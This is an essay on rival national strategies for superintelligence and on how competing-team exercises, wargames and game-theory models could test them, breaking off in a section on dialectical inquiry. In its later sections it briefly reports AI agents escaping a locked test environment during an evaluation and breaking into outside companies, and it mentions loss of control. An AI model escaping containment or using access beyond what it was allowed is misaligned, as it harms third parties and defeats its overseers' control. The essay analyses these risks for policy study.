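# Competing-Team Exercises as a Test of Rival AI Strategies

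## The rival AI strategies and the ways of testing them

An AI macrostrategy is a whole plan for how a country, or the world, should get through the development of very capable AI. It is broader than a single policy, such as a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests asking any politician who proposes such a policy whether they have a vision of where everything ends up, and a macrostrategy is an answer to that question. Most macrostrategies concern two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether to approach those thresholds at full speed, slowly, jointly or not at all.

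A competing-team exercise is one way to examine such a disagreement. Separate teams each build the best case for a different strategy and present it to the same decision-maker, as three teams did for President Eisenhower in Project Solarium in 1953. Other methods include red teams and wargames.

### Why the strategies are hard to test

Nobody can try the strategies one after another and choose the best. A global halt and a race to superintelligence cannot both happen in the same decade, and there is no second world for comparison.

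Some outcomes may also be permanent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) trace this danger to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. In their example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if the copies together speed up research only tenfold, a decade of progress fits into a year, and people may lose the ability to follow or stop it. They write that "there may be only one chance to get this right", because people who have lost control cannot go back to a safer arrangement. Nobody can rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster itself.

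That argument applies better to the end of the process than to its beginning. A government can require companies to register their AI chips, watch what happens for two years and repeal the rule. But we would learn very little from those two years about how Beijing or Washington would behave when one of them expected superintelligence within a month, and the strategies differ most on that question.

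The testing happens mostly on paper, and each camp does its own. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss three rival strategies in a paragraph each. The moratorium they reject is voluntary and has no means of verification, which makes it easy to call ineffective. Advocates of a halt have since drafted one with inspectors, chip tracking and sanctions. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours a halt, describe four scenarios. They note that earlier accounts of these scenarios are often vague and acknowledge that they "may have misrepresented others' positions". They rate the danger of losing control of AI as low under their own preferred scenario, high under two of the others and middling under the last. Advocates of those three would presumably rate them differently.

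### Six strategies, as their supporters put them

Supporters of a halt want all frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, to stop for years or indefinitely. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Over 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* came out. The case for a halt rests on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the MIRI team treats loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and thinks learning to build it safely could take decades. The team first wants an "off switch" of laws, institutions and technical controls, which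 governments could build now and use once they agreed to halt development.

A halt needs somebody to run it, so it overlaps with international control, the strategy of placing the most dangerous AI development under a binding treaty or a joint body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also from MIRI, drafts such a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council. The coalition would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a little less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computation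 needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and would fall below the monitored range.

The draft provides for diplomacy with violators, then sanctions, then action to disrupt their projects. These measures partly address the complaint that moratoriums are unenforceable, but not the complaint that the great powers would never sign one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist.

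Other advocates of international control would keep building AI, but in one shared project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues liken it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, and observe that it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project has. Scher and colleagues include a similar idea, a globally monitored AI project, among the conditions that might justify ending their halt.

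Under a verified slowdown, rival powers agree to develop AI slowly and inspect each other's chips and data centres. The fullest statement of this strategy is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. The project told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that the work might then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". It disagrees with supporters of a halt mainly over whether an agreement between the United States and China would last and whether more capable AI would do much to help safety research. According to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a halt is better if the agreement would last and more capable AI would help little. If the agreement would probably collapse, and more capable AI would help and could be handled safely, it is better to keep moving while the agreement holds.

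Advocates of racing believe that somebody will build superintelligence soon and that it matters enormously who does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military and economic advantage, that the United States and its allies should reach it before China, and that a comfortable lead would give them room to make it safe. The MIRI team drew on Aschenbrenner and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei for its scenario of a US national project. Hendrycks and colleagues object that rivals would spot such a project by satellite and would attack it rather than accept permanent inferiority.

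A larger lead allows more caution. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a milder version of the argument, devoting seven of its 23 recommendations on automated AI research to extending the American lead. Someone who opposes the race could still want a lead for the institute's stated purpose, which is to gain time and bargaining power for managing the risks.

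Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that endanger them. Its main advocate has been Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His examples in *d/acc* (2025) include vaccines that any modern hospital could make from open instructions, filtered indoor air, and software that is hard to hack. People can live without a strong protector when defence is easy, but Buterin expects easy attack to lead to a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest. He therefore distrusts safety plans that give more power to a central authority.

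Buterin reports that the most compelling criticism came from people who expect superintelligence within about six years, too soon for better vaccines and air filters to matter much. His answer begins with legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI. If that were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation every week. This fallback amounts to a temporary halt, but the critics mostly pass over it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Buterin's earlier essay of 2023 and rejects the approach in a couple of sentences, arguing that biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. The objection is serious, and Scher and colleagues repeat it at more length, but it applies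 to the defensive technologies and not to the fallback.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their strategy of deterrence by sabotage mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival closing in on superintelligence has reason to fear the result whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so it will try to disable the project. It might start with spying, move on to tampering with training runs and then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Because each side knows this, neither tries to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the position of the leading powers, and that states should make it more stable by making the steps of escalation clear to each other, siting data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They do not expect the standoff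 to last for decades, and hope that fear of sabotage will push states towards verification. The MIRI researchers doubt that the standoff is stable, because it works only while each side can see and reach the other's projects, and both conditions could change if frontier AI came to need fewer chips.

### Where the choice stands in late 2026

None of the six strategies has won. The United States and China have a bilateral dialogue on AI, which the Institute for Progress wants Washington to use to prepare verification measures, but they have no agreement on the pace of development. China also aims to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The companies' position shifted in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least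 two outside companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It had 1,324 signers when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. In September the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety went further and called on the companies to set up a pacing framework among themselves at once, in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026).

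The employees' letter leaves the choice of strategy open, apparently on purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes the full text and points out that the signers want mechanisms ready for later use and do not ask anyone to slow down now. People with very different plans could therefore sign. One OpenAI signer wrote of a possible indefinite ban on AI development, while another was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to many superintelligences. Amodei also signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

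The Institute for Progress calls the word "pacing" vague and proposes its own definition. Experts would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the letter understated the danger of extinction. By one rough count on the day of publication, the signers made up about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with senior people over-represented.

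Any plan that depends on inspection also needs a way to verify how a rival uses its AI chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no technology for doing this is mature, and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on it. An exercise can't supply the missing technology, but a good one might show how much of a plan would fail without it.

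### The formats

Organisers use the names of these exercises loosely, and an event called a wargame is often a tabletop exercise. The formats differ in who plays, who judges and what results they produce.

| Format | Who plays | Who judges | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing-team exercise | Separate teams, each with its own strategy to argue | The decision-maker whom all the teams brief | Rival plans at full strength, and sometimes a choice between them |
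| Red team | A group assigned to find how one plan fails, often by playing the opponent | Usually the plan's owner | A list of weaknesses |
| Wargame | People on opposing sides, whose moves change the situation the others face | An umpire or a set of rules | A chain of moves and consequences |
| Tabletop exercise | People in official roles, responding to a scenario | A facilitator, often with the players themselves | Gaps in procedure, authority or preparation |
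| Adversarial collaboration | People who disagree and do joint work | A standard of evidence that both sides set in advance | A shared result, or a clearer account of the crux |

Several methods could test the claim that a rival would sabotage any rush to build superintelligence. A red team could play the engineers trying to hide the project and report which tricks might work. In a wargame, a player representing the Chinese leadership would have to decide whether to strike, with incomplete intelligence and an American team ready to respond. A tabletop exercise would more likely show that nobody in the room knew who had the authority to answer a cyberattack on a private data centre. In an adversarial collaboration, Hendrycks and the MIRI researchers might agree beforehand on what evidence about the visibility of AI projects would change either side's view. None of these would establish whether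 deterrence by sabotage is better than a treaty. A competing-team exercise presents both options to someone who has to choose between them, though its teams may only argue and never face an opponent who makes a move.

The result of an exercise depends as much on who judges it as on who plays. A plan's owner can dismiss a red team's findings. An umpire who believes that cyberattacks seldom work will rule that most of them fail, and the players will mistake that assumption for a finding.

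"Red-teaming" in AI now probably more often means attacking a model itself, for instance by searching for inputs that make it give forbidden help or misbehave. The tester can repeat the attack, count the successes, give the developer the result and test again after a repair. Testers can't do this with a whole plan, because it depends on governments and companies that do not yet face the situation in question, and an objection such as "China would cheat" has no success rate to measure. Tests of models can still inform arguments about plans. OpenAI's agents broke out during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its own training. The incident exposed a containment failure and changed a decision, but it did not show whether the world should respond with a treaty, a slowdown or better security.

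### Two tests of an exercise

The first test is whether an exercise found a flaw that later events or later analysis confirmed. Events can confirm a flaw only if somebody tries the plan. When a red team's criticism leads leaders to abandon a plan, that cannot happen, so the most successful exercises leave the least evidence. Confirmation then has to come from analysis, such as a review of the other side's archives, a technical measurement, or a study by people with no stake in the answer. The test should also count false alarms, because a team that lists forty objections will be right about a few of them, which is of little use to a decision-maker who cannot tell which ones.

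The second test is whether the exercise changed a decision. An exercise can be right and still fail this test. One that is wrong but changes a great deal is worse than no exercise.

Influence is hard to establish, as the events of July 2026 show. *AI 2040* appeared early in the month, OpenAI disclosed the break-in on the 21st, and the employees published their letter on the 28th. If Congress now voted money for verification technology, supporters of the scenario, people alarmed by the break-in and signers of the letter could each claim the credit, and none could prove it. People have trouble identifying what changed even their own minds. When the letter came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, revised his published probabilities for how the world will handle AI. Mowshowitz records that he attributed the change largely to that day's news, but also to other evidence from the previous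 two months or so. Kokotajlo keeps numerical forecasts and was trying to be exact, and ministers and presidents rarely do either.

Governments also keep the relevant papers secret for decades, and until those are released, accounts usually come from the organisers and players, who have reason to remember the exercise as important. Some leaders commission an exercise to build support for a choice they have already made. Others keep the same policy but understand it better afterwards, a benefit that comparing their decisions before and after the exercise would miss.

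Good evidence that an exercise influenced policy would include a record of what the decision-maker preferred beforehand and a document from the time that links the change in policy to a particular finding. The change should also be in the direction the finding supports, and no war, election or budget crisis should explain it equally well. Few exercises produce this much evidence. A participant's statement that the exercise "informed" policy is weak evidence, and a policy change that came after the exercise, with nothing else to connect them, is weaker still.

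## What a contest between plans could reveal, in theory

Rivals are useful mainly because people rarely search their own plans hard enough to find every flaw, though a careful team could in principle, and because some flaws appear only when somebody else makes a move. The main concern is that a contest may reward whoever argues best.

### Why rivals might find more

People tend to scrutinise other people's arguments more strictly than their own. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) describes this asymmetry as part of the argumentative theory of reasoning, which treats reasoning as a social activity. People making a case stop at the first argument that seems good enough, while their listeners look for the weak step because they fear being manipulated. If the theory is right, a team that favours racing will list the ways China could evade a treaty more thoroughly than a team that favours the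 treaty.

The supporting evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. About 90 per cent of people working alone fail the abstract version, while small groups solve it 70 to 80 per cent of the time, provided at least one member has seen the answer. That member explains it and the others recognise that it is right. Unlike the puzzle, the question of whether the United States should race has no provable answer. I expect the effect to carry over best to the puzzle-like parts of a plan, such as whether inspectors with a given level of access could miss a data centre of a given size.

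Using separate teams also delays agreement. *Better Together?*, a study of how groups deliberate about public AI systems, gives an example of what can happen without separate teams.

*Better Together?* (2024) describes a group of volunteers from a civil society organisation who voted to deploy the system after three members switched from no to yes. One switched for the sake of harmony and another followed. A remark that AI was inevitable then hurried the group into a decision while some members still disagreed. The paper compares this to groupthink, in which people put agreement ahead of weighing alternatives, and suggests that the group lacked anyone to argue the other side. One group proves little, and laboratory tests of assigned dissent give better evidence. Still, the staff of a single ministry have careers to protect as well as harmony, and teams that work apart cannot give way to each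 other before they have written their cases.

Disagreement can also make people look for more facts. Che and Kartik (2009), cited in *Whose Bias?* (2021), found that an adviser whose opinion differs from the decision-maker's has more incentive to gather information. An adviser who thinks the president is mistaken expects new facts to help, while one who already agrees has little to gain from them.

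Competition for a prize is less reliable. In the experiment reported in *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), competitors who had information about both their peers' strategies and their scores gathered less evidence. Competitive rewards may have led people to gather more evidence when they had no such information. An organiser might therefore keep the teams from seeing each other's drafts until they present.

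Opponents can also do things that the planner never imagined. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling made this point in a 1987 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020). He wrote that games hold people's attention and let a player in the role of a Russian leader mock American policy with little risk. Analysts could in principle reach the same insights without those advantages, but nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them.

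Suppose a team drafts a treaty that lets inspectors into every large data centre. The team will anticipate hidden data centres, as everybody does, but it may not anticipate a Chinese player who complies fully and then uses the inspection clause to demand American companies' customer records. Schelling's argument therefore supports games more than briefings.

### How a contest can mislead

Economists have asked a similar question about courts, modelling whether a judge learns more from two opposed advocates or from one neutral inquiry. Shin (1998) found that the judge always learns more from the advocates, even though either may turn out to know nothing. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) lets the advocates misrepresent their evidence, and the judge then learns more from the neutral inquiry under some conditions.

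Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, ask what a second, opposed advocate adds to the first. Both advocates know the facts and can distort them, but larger distortions do them more harm, for example to their reputations. The second advocate restrains the first but also introduces distortions of its own. Adding a second advocate helps the decision-maker on balance if misreporting would harm that advocate enough. A very sceptical decision-maker can sometimes do better with one advocate than with two.

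In AI strategy, teams can distort some of the most important points with the least risk to themselves. Satellite images can embarrass a team that understates the size of a Chinese data centre, but understating the difficulty of alignment may carry no risk for years.

Sanesi and Vaccari's advocates also know the truth, while AI strategists do not. If every team holds the same false belief, none will challenge it. A treaty team and a racing team might both assume that frontier AI needs enormous data centres, since one wants to inspect them and the other wants to build them. If better algorithms made them unnecessary, both plans could fail, and the contest would have falsely reassured the sponsor.

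The choice of players can have the same effect. If all the players in a wargame come from the same profession, they may share assumptions that none of them notices, and the sponsor could learn more about that profession than about the rival.

Skilled debaters cause a different problem. *Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) argues that greater skill helps people defend a position they have already chosen, without making them better at judging the evidence. It advises examining brilliant partisans' arguments and disregarding their confident conclusions. That takes time and technical knowledge, and a head of government is usually short of both. For debates between AI systems, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests addressing unequal skill by having the same model argue both sides. Human teams could swap sides halfway through. The 2023 paper still leaves open whether weighing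 opposing accounts of the facts leads to the truth.

The sponsor may be the hardest problem to fix. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a group can recognise better proposals if its members share standards for judging arguments, all take part, and do not differ too much in power. A contest held for a president fails the last condition by design. The president's office may also choose the teams and write the scenario, which would let it arrange for its favourite to win.

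### How accurate an exercise has to be

The numbers in this example are invented. A government has to choose between plan X, a treaty, and plan Y, a more guarded policy. Plan X scores 0.8 if the rival keeps the deal and 0.1 if it cheats. Plan Y scores 0.6 and 0.5. The government thinks the rival is equally likely to keep the deal or cheat, so it expects:

- Plan X: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45
- Plan Y: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

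It chooses Y. Now suppose it can first hold a wargame that reads the rival correctly 60 per cent of the time, whether the rival is honest or not. If the wargame indicates that the rival will keep the deal, the government should now put the chance of that at 0.6:

- Plan X: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52
- Plan Y: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56

Y is still the better choice, and a result of "cheats" favours it even more. The wargame is therefore worth nothing, because the government makes the same choice whatever the result.

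At 70 per cent accuracy, a reading of "keeps" raises X to 0.59 and Y only to 0.57, so the government switches to X. After a reading of "cheats", it stays with Y, which it expects to yield 0.53. The two readings are equally likely, so the average is (0.59 + 0.53) ÷ 2 = 0.56, which is 0.01 more than choosing Y without a wargame.

| Accuracy | X after "keeps" | Y after "keeps" | Y after "cheats" | Average with the better choice | Gain |
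|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The wargame is useful only if its accuracy exceeds two thirds, a threshold that depends on what the government believed beforehand. If the government had put the chance of an honest rival at two thirds, the plans would have tied, and even the wargame with 60 per cent accuracy would have added about 0.03.

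Too much trust can make a weak exercise harmful. A government that mistakes a 60 per cent accurate wargame for a 90 per cent accurate one will switch to X after a favourable result, expecting 0.73 when the true figure is 0.52. Its average falls to 0.53, worse than if it had held no wargame.

An exercise can also help without predicting what the rival will do. Suppose a red team finds a quicker way out of the treaty, which raises X's score against a cheating rival from 0.1 to 0.4. If the rival is as likely to cheat as not, X now scores 0.6 and beats Y by 0.05. A wargame that only predicted the rival's behaviour would need to be right about 83 per cent of the time to add as much. Since nobody knows how accurate wargames about AI are, the chance of repairing a plan is a better reason to hold a wargame than the chance of a correct forecast.

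### The arguments for and against racing

Before choosing an exercise, an organiser needs to know what each plan assumes. Racing is a good place to start, because its critics have written its assumptions down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it while rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
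3. A country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
4. Somebody else is racing or probably will.

They also give three arguments for racing. Reaching AGI earlier would bring its benefits, such as cures for diseases, sooner. Safety researchers may need more capable AI to study and to help with their work. And AI that speeds up AI research could make it possible to gain a decisive advantage soon.

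Political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed on other grounds in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, and that fast progress that rivals can observe would shorten it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that three leading companies' policies allow them to relax safeguards if others do.

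The two essays start from very different assumptions. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away and assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and computing use. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A game could test whether racing states would stay as open as Kreps hopes, but it could not show when AGI will arrive.

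In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' main assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and use it to argue against racing. If the assumption is true, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The racing state avoids that danger only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, cannot find the project, or expect to win themselves. But the argument for racing assumes that rivals understand the stakes, and a project of that size is unlikely to stay hidden. If rivals expect to win, the racing state's victory is far from certain. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

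The military advantage itself is in doubt. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal, because the defender can use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably, and the attacker can never rehearse the real strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a small lead may not be enough, and that rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centre. If Fearon is right, the winner gains less and the loser has less reason to attack. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still attack first.

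Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also put the dispute into numbers, using them only to rank the outcomes. On the racers' view, each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other 0. They then lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect the danger of catastrophe. This change gives neither country a reason to stay out of the race, because each still scores higher by racing, with 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races.

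The case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Katzke and Futerman go further and describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They also object that the United States might lose a race.

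Trust depends on inspection, and the critics of racing disagree with other specialists about what it would require. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, think military and civilian AI are so entangled that inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. Both could be right, since the first claim is about a single giant project and the second is about military AI in general. A red team that includes engineers could test the first claim fairly cheaply.

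### What players can and cannot test

The other strategies rest on similar mixtures of claims about people and claims about technology.

| Strategy | Assumptions a game can probe | Assumptions a game cannot probe |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The great powers would sign and keep complying; governments could resist pressure at home to restart; violators would back down before a war | Alignment is hard enough to need decades; dangerous training will stay large enough to detect |
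| International control | States would share authority over the project; members would not run secret projects of their own | A joint project could solve alignment; it could stay ahead of a secret one |
| Verified slowdown | Both sides would accept inspectors; the deal would survive an ambiguous sign of cheating or a change of president | Inspection technology will work; more capable AI will help safety research enough; AI will not speed up research too sharply |
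| Racing | The rival will race whatever we do; it will not attack; the leader will use its lead for safety | AGI is near; it gives a decisive advantage; developers can solve alignment in a hurry |
| Defensive acceleration | Governments and companies would pay for defences; leaders would use the emergency brake on computing in time | Defence can become cheaper than attack; the defences will arrive before superintelligence |
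| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals understand each other's red lines; sabotage would not escalate into war | AI projects will stay visible and easy to disrupt; sabotage would delay them for long enough |

Every strategy has advantages and drawbacks, so no game can settle the choice alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nobody can have decisive evidence about how hard alignment is until sufficiently capable systems exist. An umpire would have to assume a level of difficulty, so a good organiser would run the game twice, once assuming alignment is easy and once assuming it is hard, and see whether the players' choices change.

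Games do better with the middle column, but their results depend on who plays. An American professor playing Xi Jinping shows how an American professor thinks Xi would act. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) partly deals with this by repetition: it was run around the world over two years to compare behaviour across countries and cultures. Leaders from government, industry, universities and the military play a national security cabinet in a crisis that involves new technology, domestic politics and nuclear threats. A game about a single crisis still can't cover the whole column, because it doesn't show whether a treaty would survive years of inspections.

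### Comparisons without players

Analysts can also compare strategies without running a game. They can use equations, rank the strategies, or write out a future in which a plan works, a method called scenario scrutiny. These methods cost less than a game and make assumptions easier to see.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates,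 both payoffs fall by c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

If a country's rival stays at the baseline pace, accelerating raises the country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff and subtracts c. If the rival accelerates, both countries lose c whether or not the first country accelerates too, so it always gains by accelerating.

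The result depends on which quantity is larger:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both accelerate, and both end up worse off than if neither had.
- If it is less than c, the countries are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race, and each country's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.

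If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3 (all invented numbers), accelerating against a slower rival gains 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c is 1, both countries race and score 5 each, although both would have scored 6 by holding back. If c is 3, both can hold back and score 6 each, but if each suspects the other of racing, both could still race and score 3.

Abraham and her colleagues also extend the game to many rounds. AGI arrives at an unpredictable time, and until then each country earns returns from ordinary AI progress. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off and the countries earn more in the meantime when both hold back than when both race. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates, but the threat works only if the country making it can detect the other's acceleration.

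The formula shows what the two camps disagree about but doesn't measure it. A supporter of racing and a supporter of a halt could both accept the formula and insert different values for c. The result also depends on assuming that one accelerating country causes the full cost. Suppose that, in the example above, the cost is 3 when one country accelerates and 5 when both do. A country facing an accelerating rival would then score 1.4 by holding back and 1 by accelerating too, so restraint would be the better choice in every case. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations.

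They also assume that both countries see the same risks. If Washington put c at 3 and Beijing put it at 1, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did, and Washington's best reply would be to accelerate too. An organiser could add to the theory by giving two teams of human players different intelligence about the risks and seeing whether they convince each other before the race starts.

An analysis published online in 2024 ranks three strategies under different assumptions about how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The first, cooperative development, uses national and international rules to favour trustworthy developers and defensive AI. In the second, strategic advantage, the United States or an allied coalition speeds up and takes control of its AI companies. The third is a global moratorium.

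Cooperative development is the best plan when alignment is easier and there is more time. The case for strategic advantage gets stronger when AI is less than about five years away and alignment is easy or moderately hard. The moratorium is best when alignment is very hard, unless AI is decades away. The case for it also gets stronger when AI is extremely close, even if alignment is easier, and Brundage's forecast implies that AI is now that close.

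The ranking depends on the analysts' judgement, and a game cannot test either of its variables. The analysts also set aside most of what a game can test. They treat all three strategies as feasible in principle, assume that good-faith engagement with China is possible, and draw their map for a reader with no initial preference among the strategies. The squares where the moratorium wins are therefore of little use to a reader who thinks Beijing would never sign one.

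The analysis is more useful for deciding the order in which to try the strategies. A government can move from cooperative development to a moratorium by gradually tightening its rules. Moving from a national race back to cooperation is much harder, because the race has damaged the trust that cooperation needs. Lifting a moratorium could also be dangerous if chips had kept improving, since developers could then advance very quickly. A government that is unsure of both variables therefore has a reason to start with the strategy that is easiest to leave.

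The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, tested smaller policies for CFG's *AI Preparedness*. It began with more than 40 options for Europe and five scenarios:

- **Plateau:** AI progress slows.
- **Big AI:** a few companies dominate.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete.
- **Diplomacy:** an incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international cooperation.
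- **Takeoff:** AI systems automate their own research.

Seven staff members scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and judged how it would fare in each scenario. They recorded their confidence in each option and chose their top ten. CFG kept 20 options that did well across the scenarios, and flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three scorers saw serious risks in particular scenarios. CFG rated a partnership with countries such as Britain, Japan and India, for example, as essential in the arms race but only moderately useful in a takeoff, which may move too fast for diplomacy.

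This kind of test favours policies that never do very badly. In the invented example it would favour plan Y, whose scores barely change with the rival's behaviour, even if the government had good evidence that the rival would keep the deal. CFG acknowledges that the list may leave out options that suit only one future. A halt or an all-out race would probably be left out for that reason, so the method is little help in choosing between whole strategies.

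The scores are also rough. CFG describes them as indicative, and its summary and conclusion give different sets of six "very urgent" options. The method does not capture how the options depend on one another, although CFG warns governments against picking from the list because missing parts would undermine the whole. Nobody played the other side, so the scores also don't reflect how rivals might respond. For example, a European "CERN for AI" may look valuable in the arms race scenario, but less so if an American player offers its best researchers three times their salary.

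## Controlled experiments on organised disagreement and on wargames

Business researchers have been testing contests between plans since the 1970s, usually on small groups of students or managers. They give some groups a procedure for disagreeing, tell others to reach a consensus, and compare the results. Political scientists now run similar experiments with wargames, playing the same game many times with one feature changed. None of these experiments involves a real national strategy, but they have comparison groups, which a one-time exercise for a president lacks.

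### Plans and counter-plans

Most of the business experiments start from an idea of the management researcher Richard Mason, who published *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* in 1969. Mason thought that planners' assumptions did much to shape their plans. A good planning method should therefore expose the assumptions, so that managers can reconsider them, and suggest better ones. His method, dialectical inquiry, works like this:

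1. The planners set out the plan that management favours and list the assumptions behind it.
2. Someone builds a counter-plan on opposite assumptions, using the same data.
3. An advocate for each plan argues in front of the managers and interprets the data in that plan's favour.
4. The managers draw up a new plan from the assumptions they still believe.

Mason tried this at a company called RMK Abrasives, where two groups of top executives held nearly opposite views about how to run the business. He presented both sides himself and showed that ordinary figures, such as profit and return on investment, could each support either plan. The executives had thought they were arguing about the data, but they actually disagreed about assumptions. It is a good demonstration, but there was no comparison company that planned without the debate, and Mason both invented the method and ran the test.

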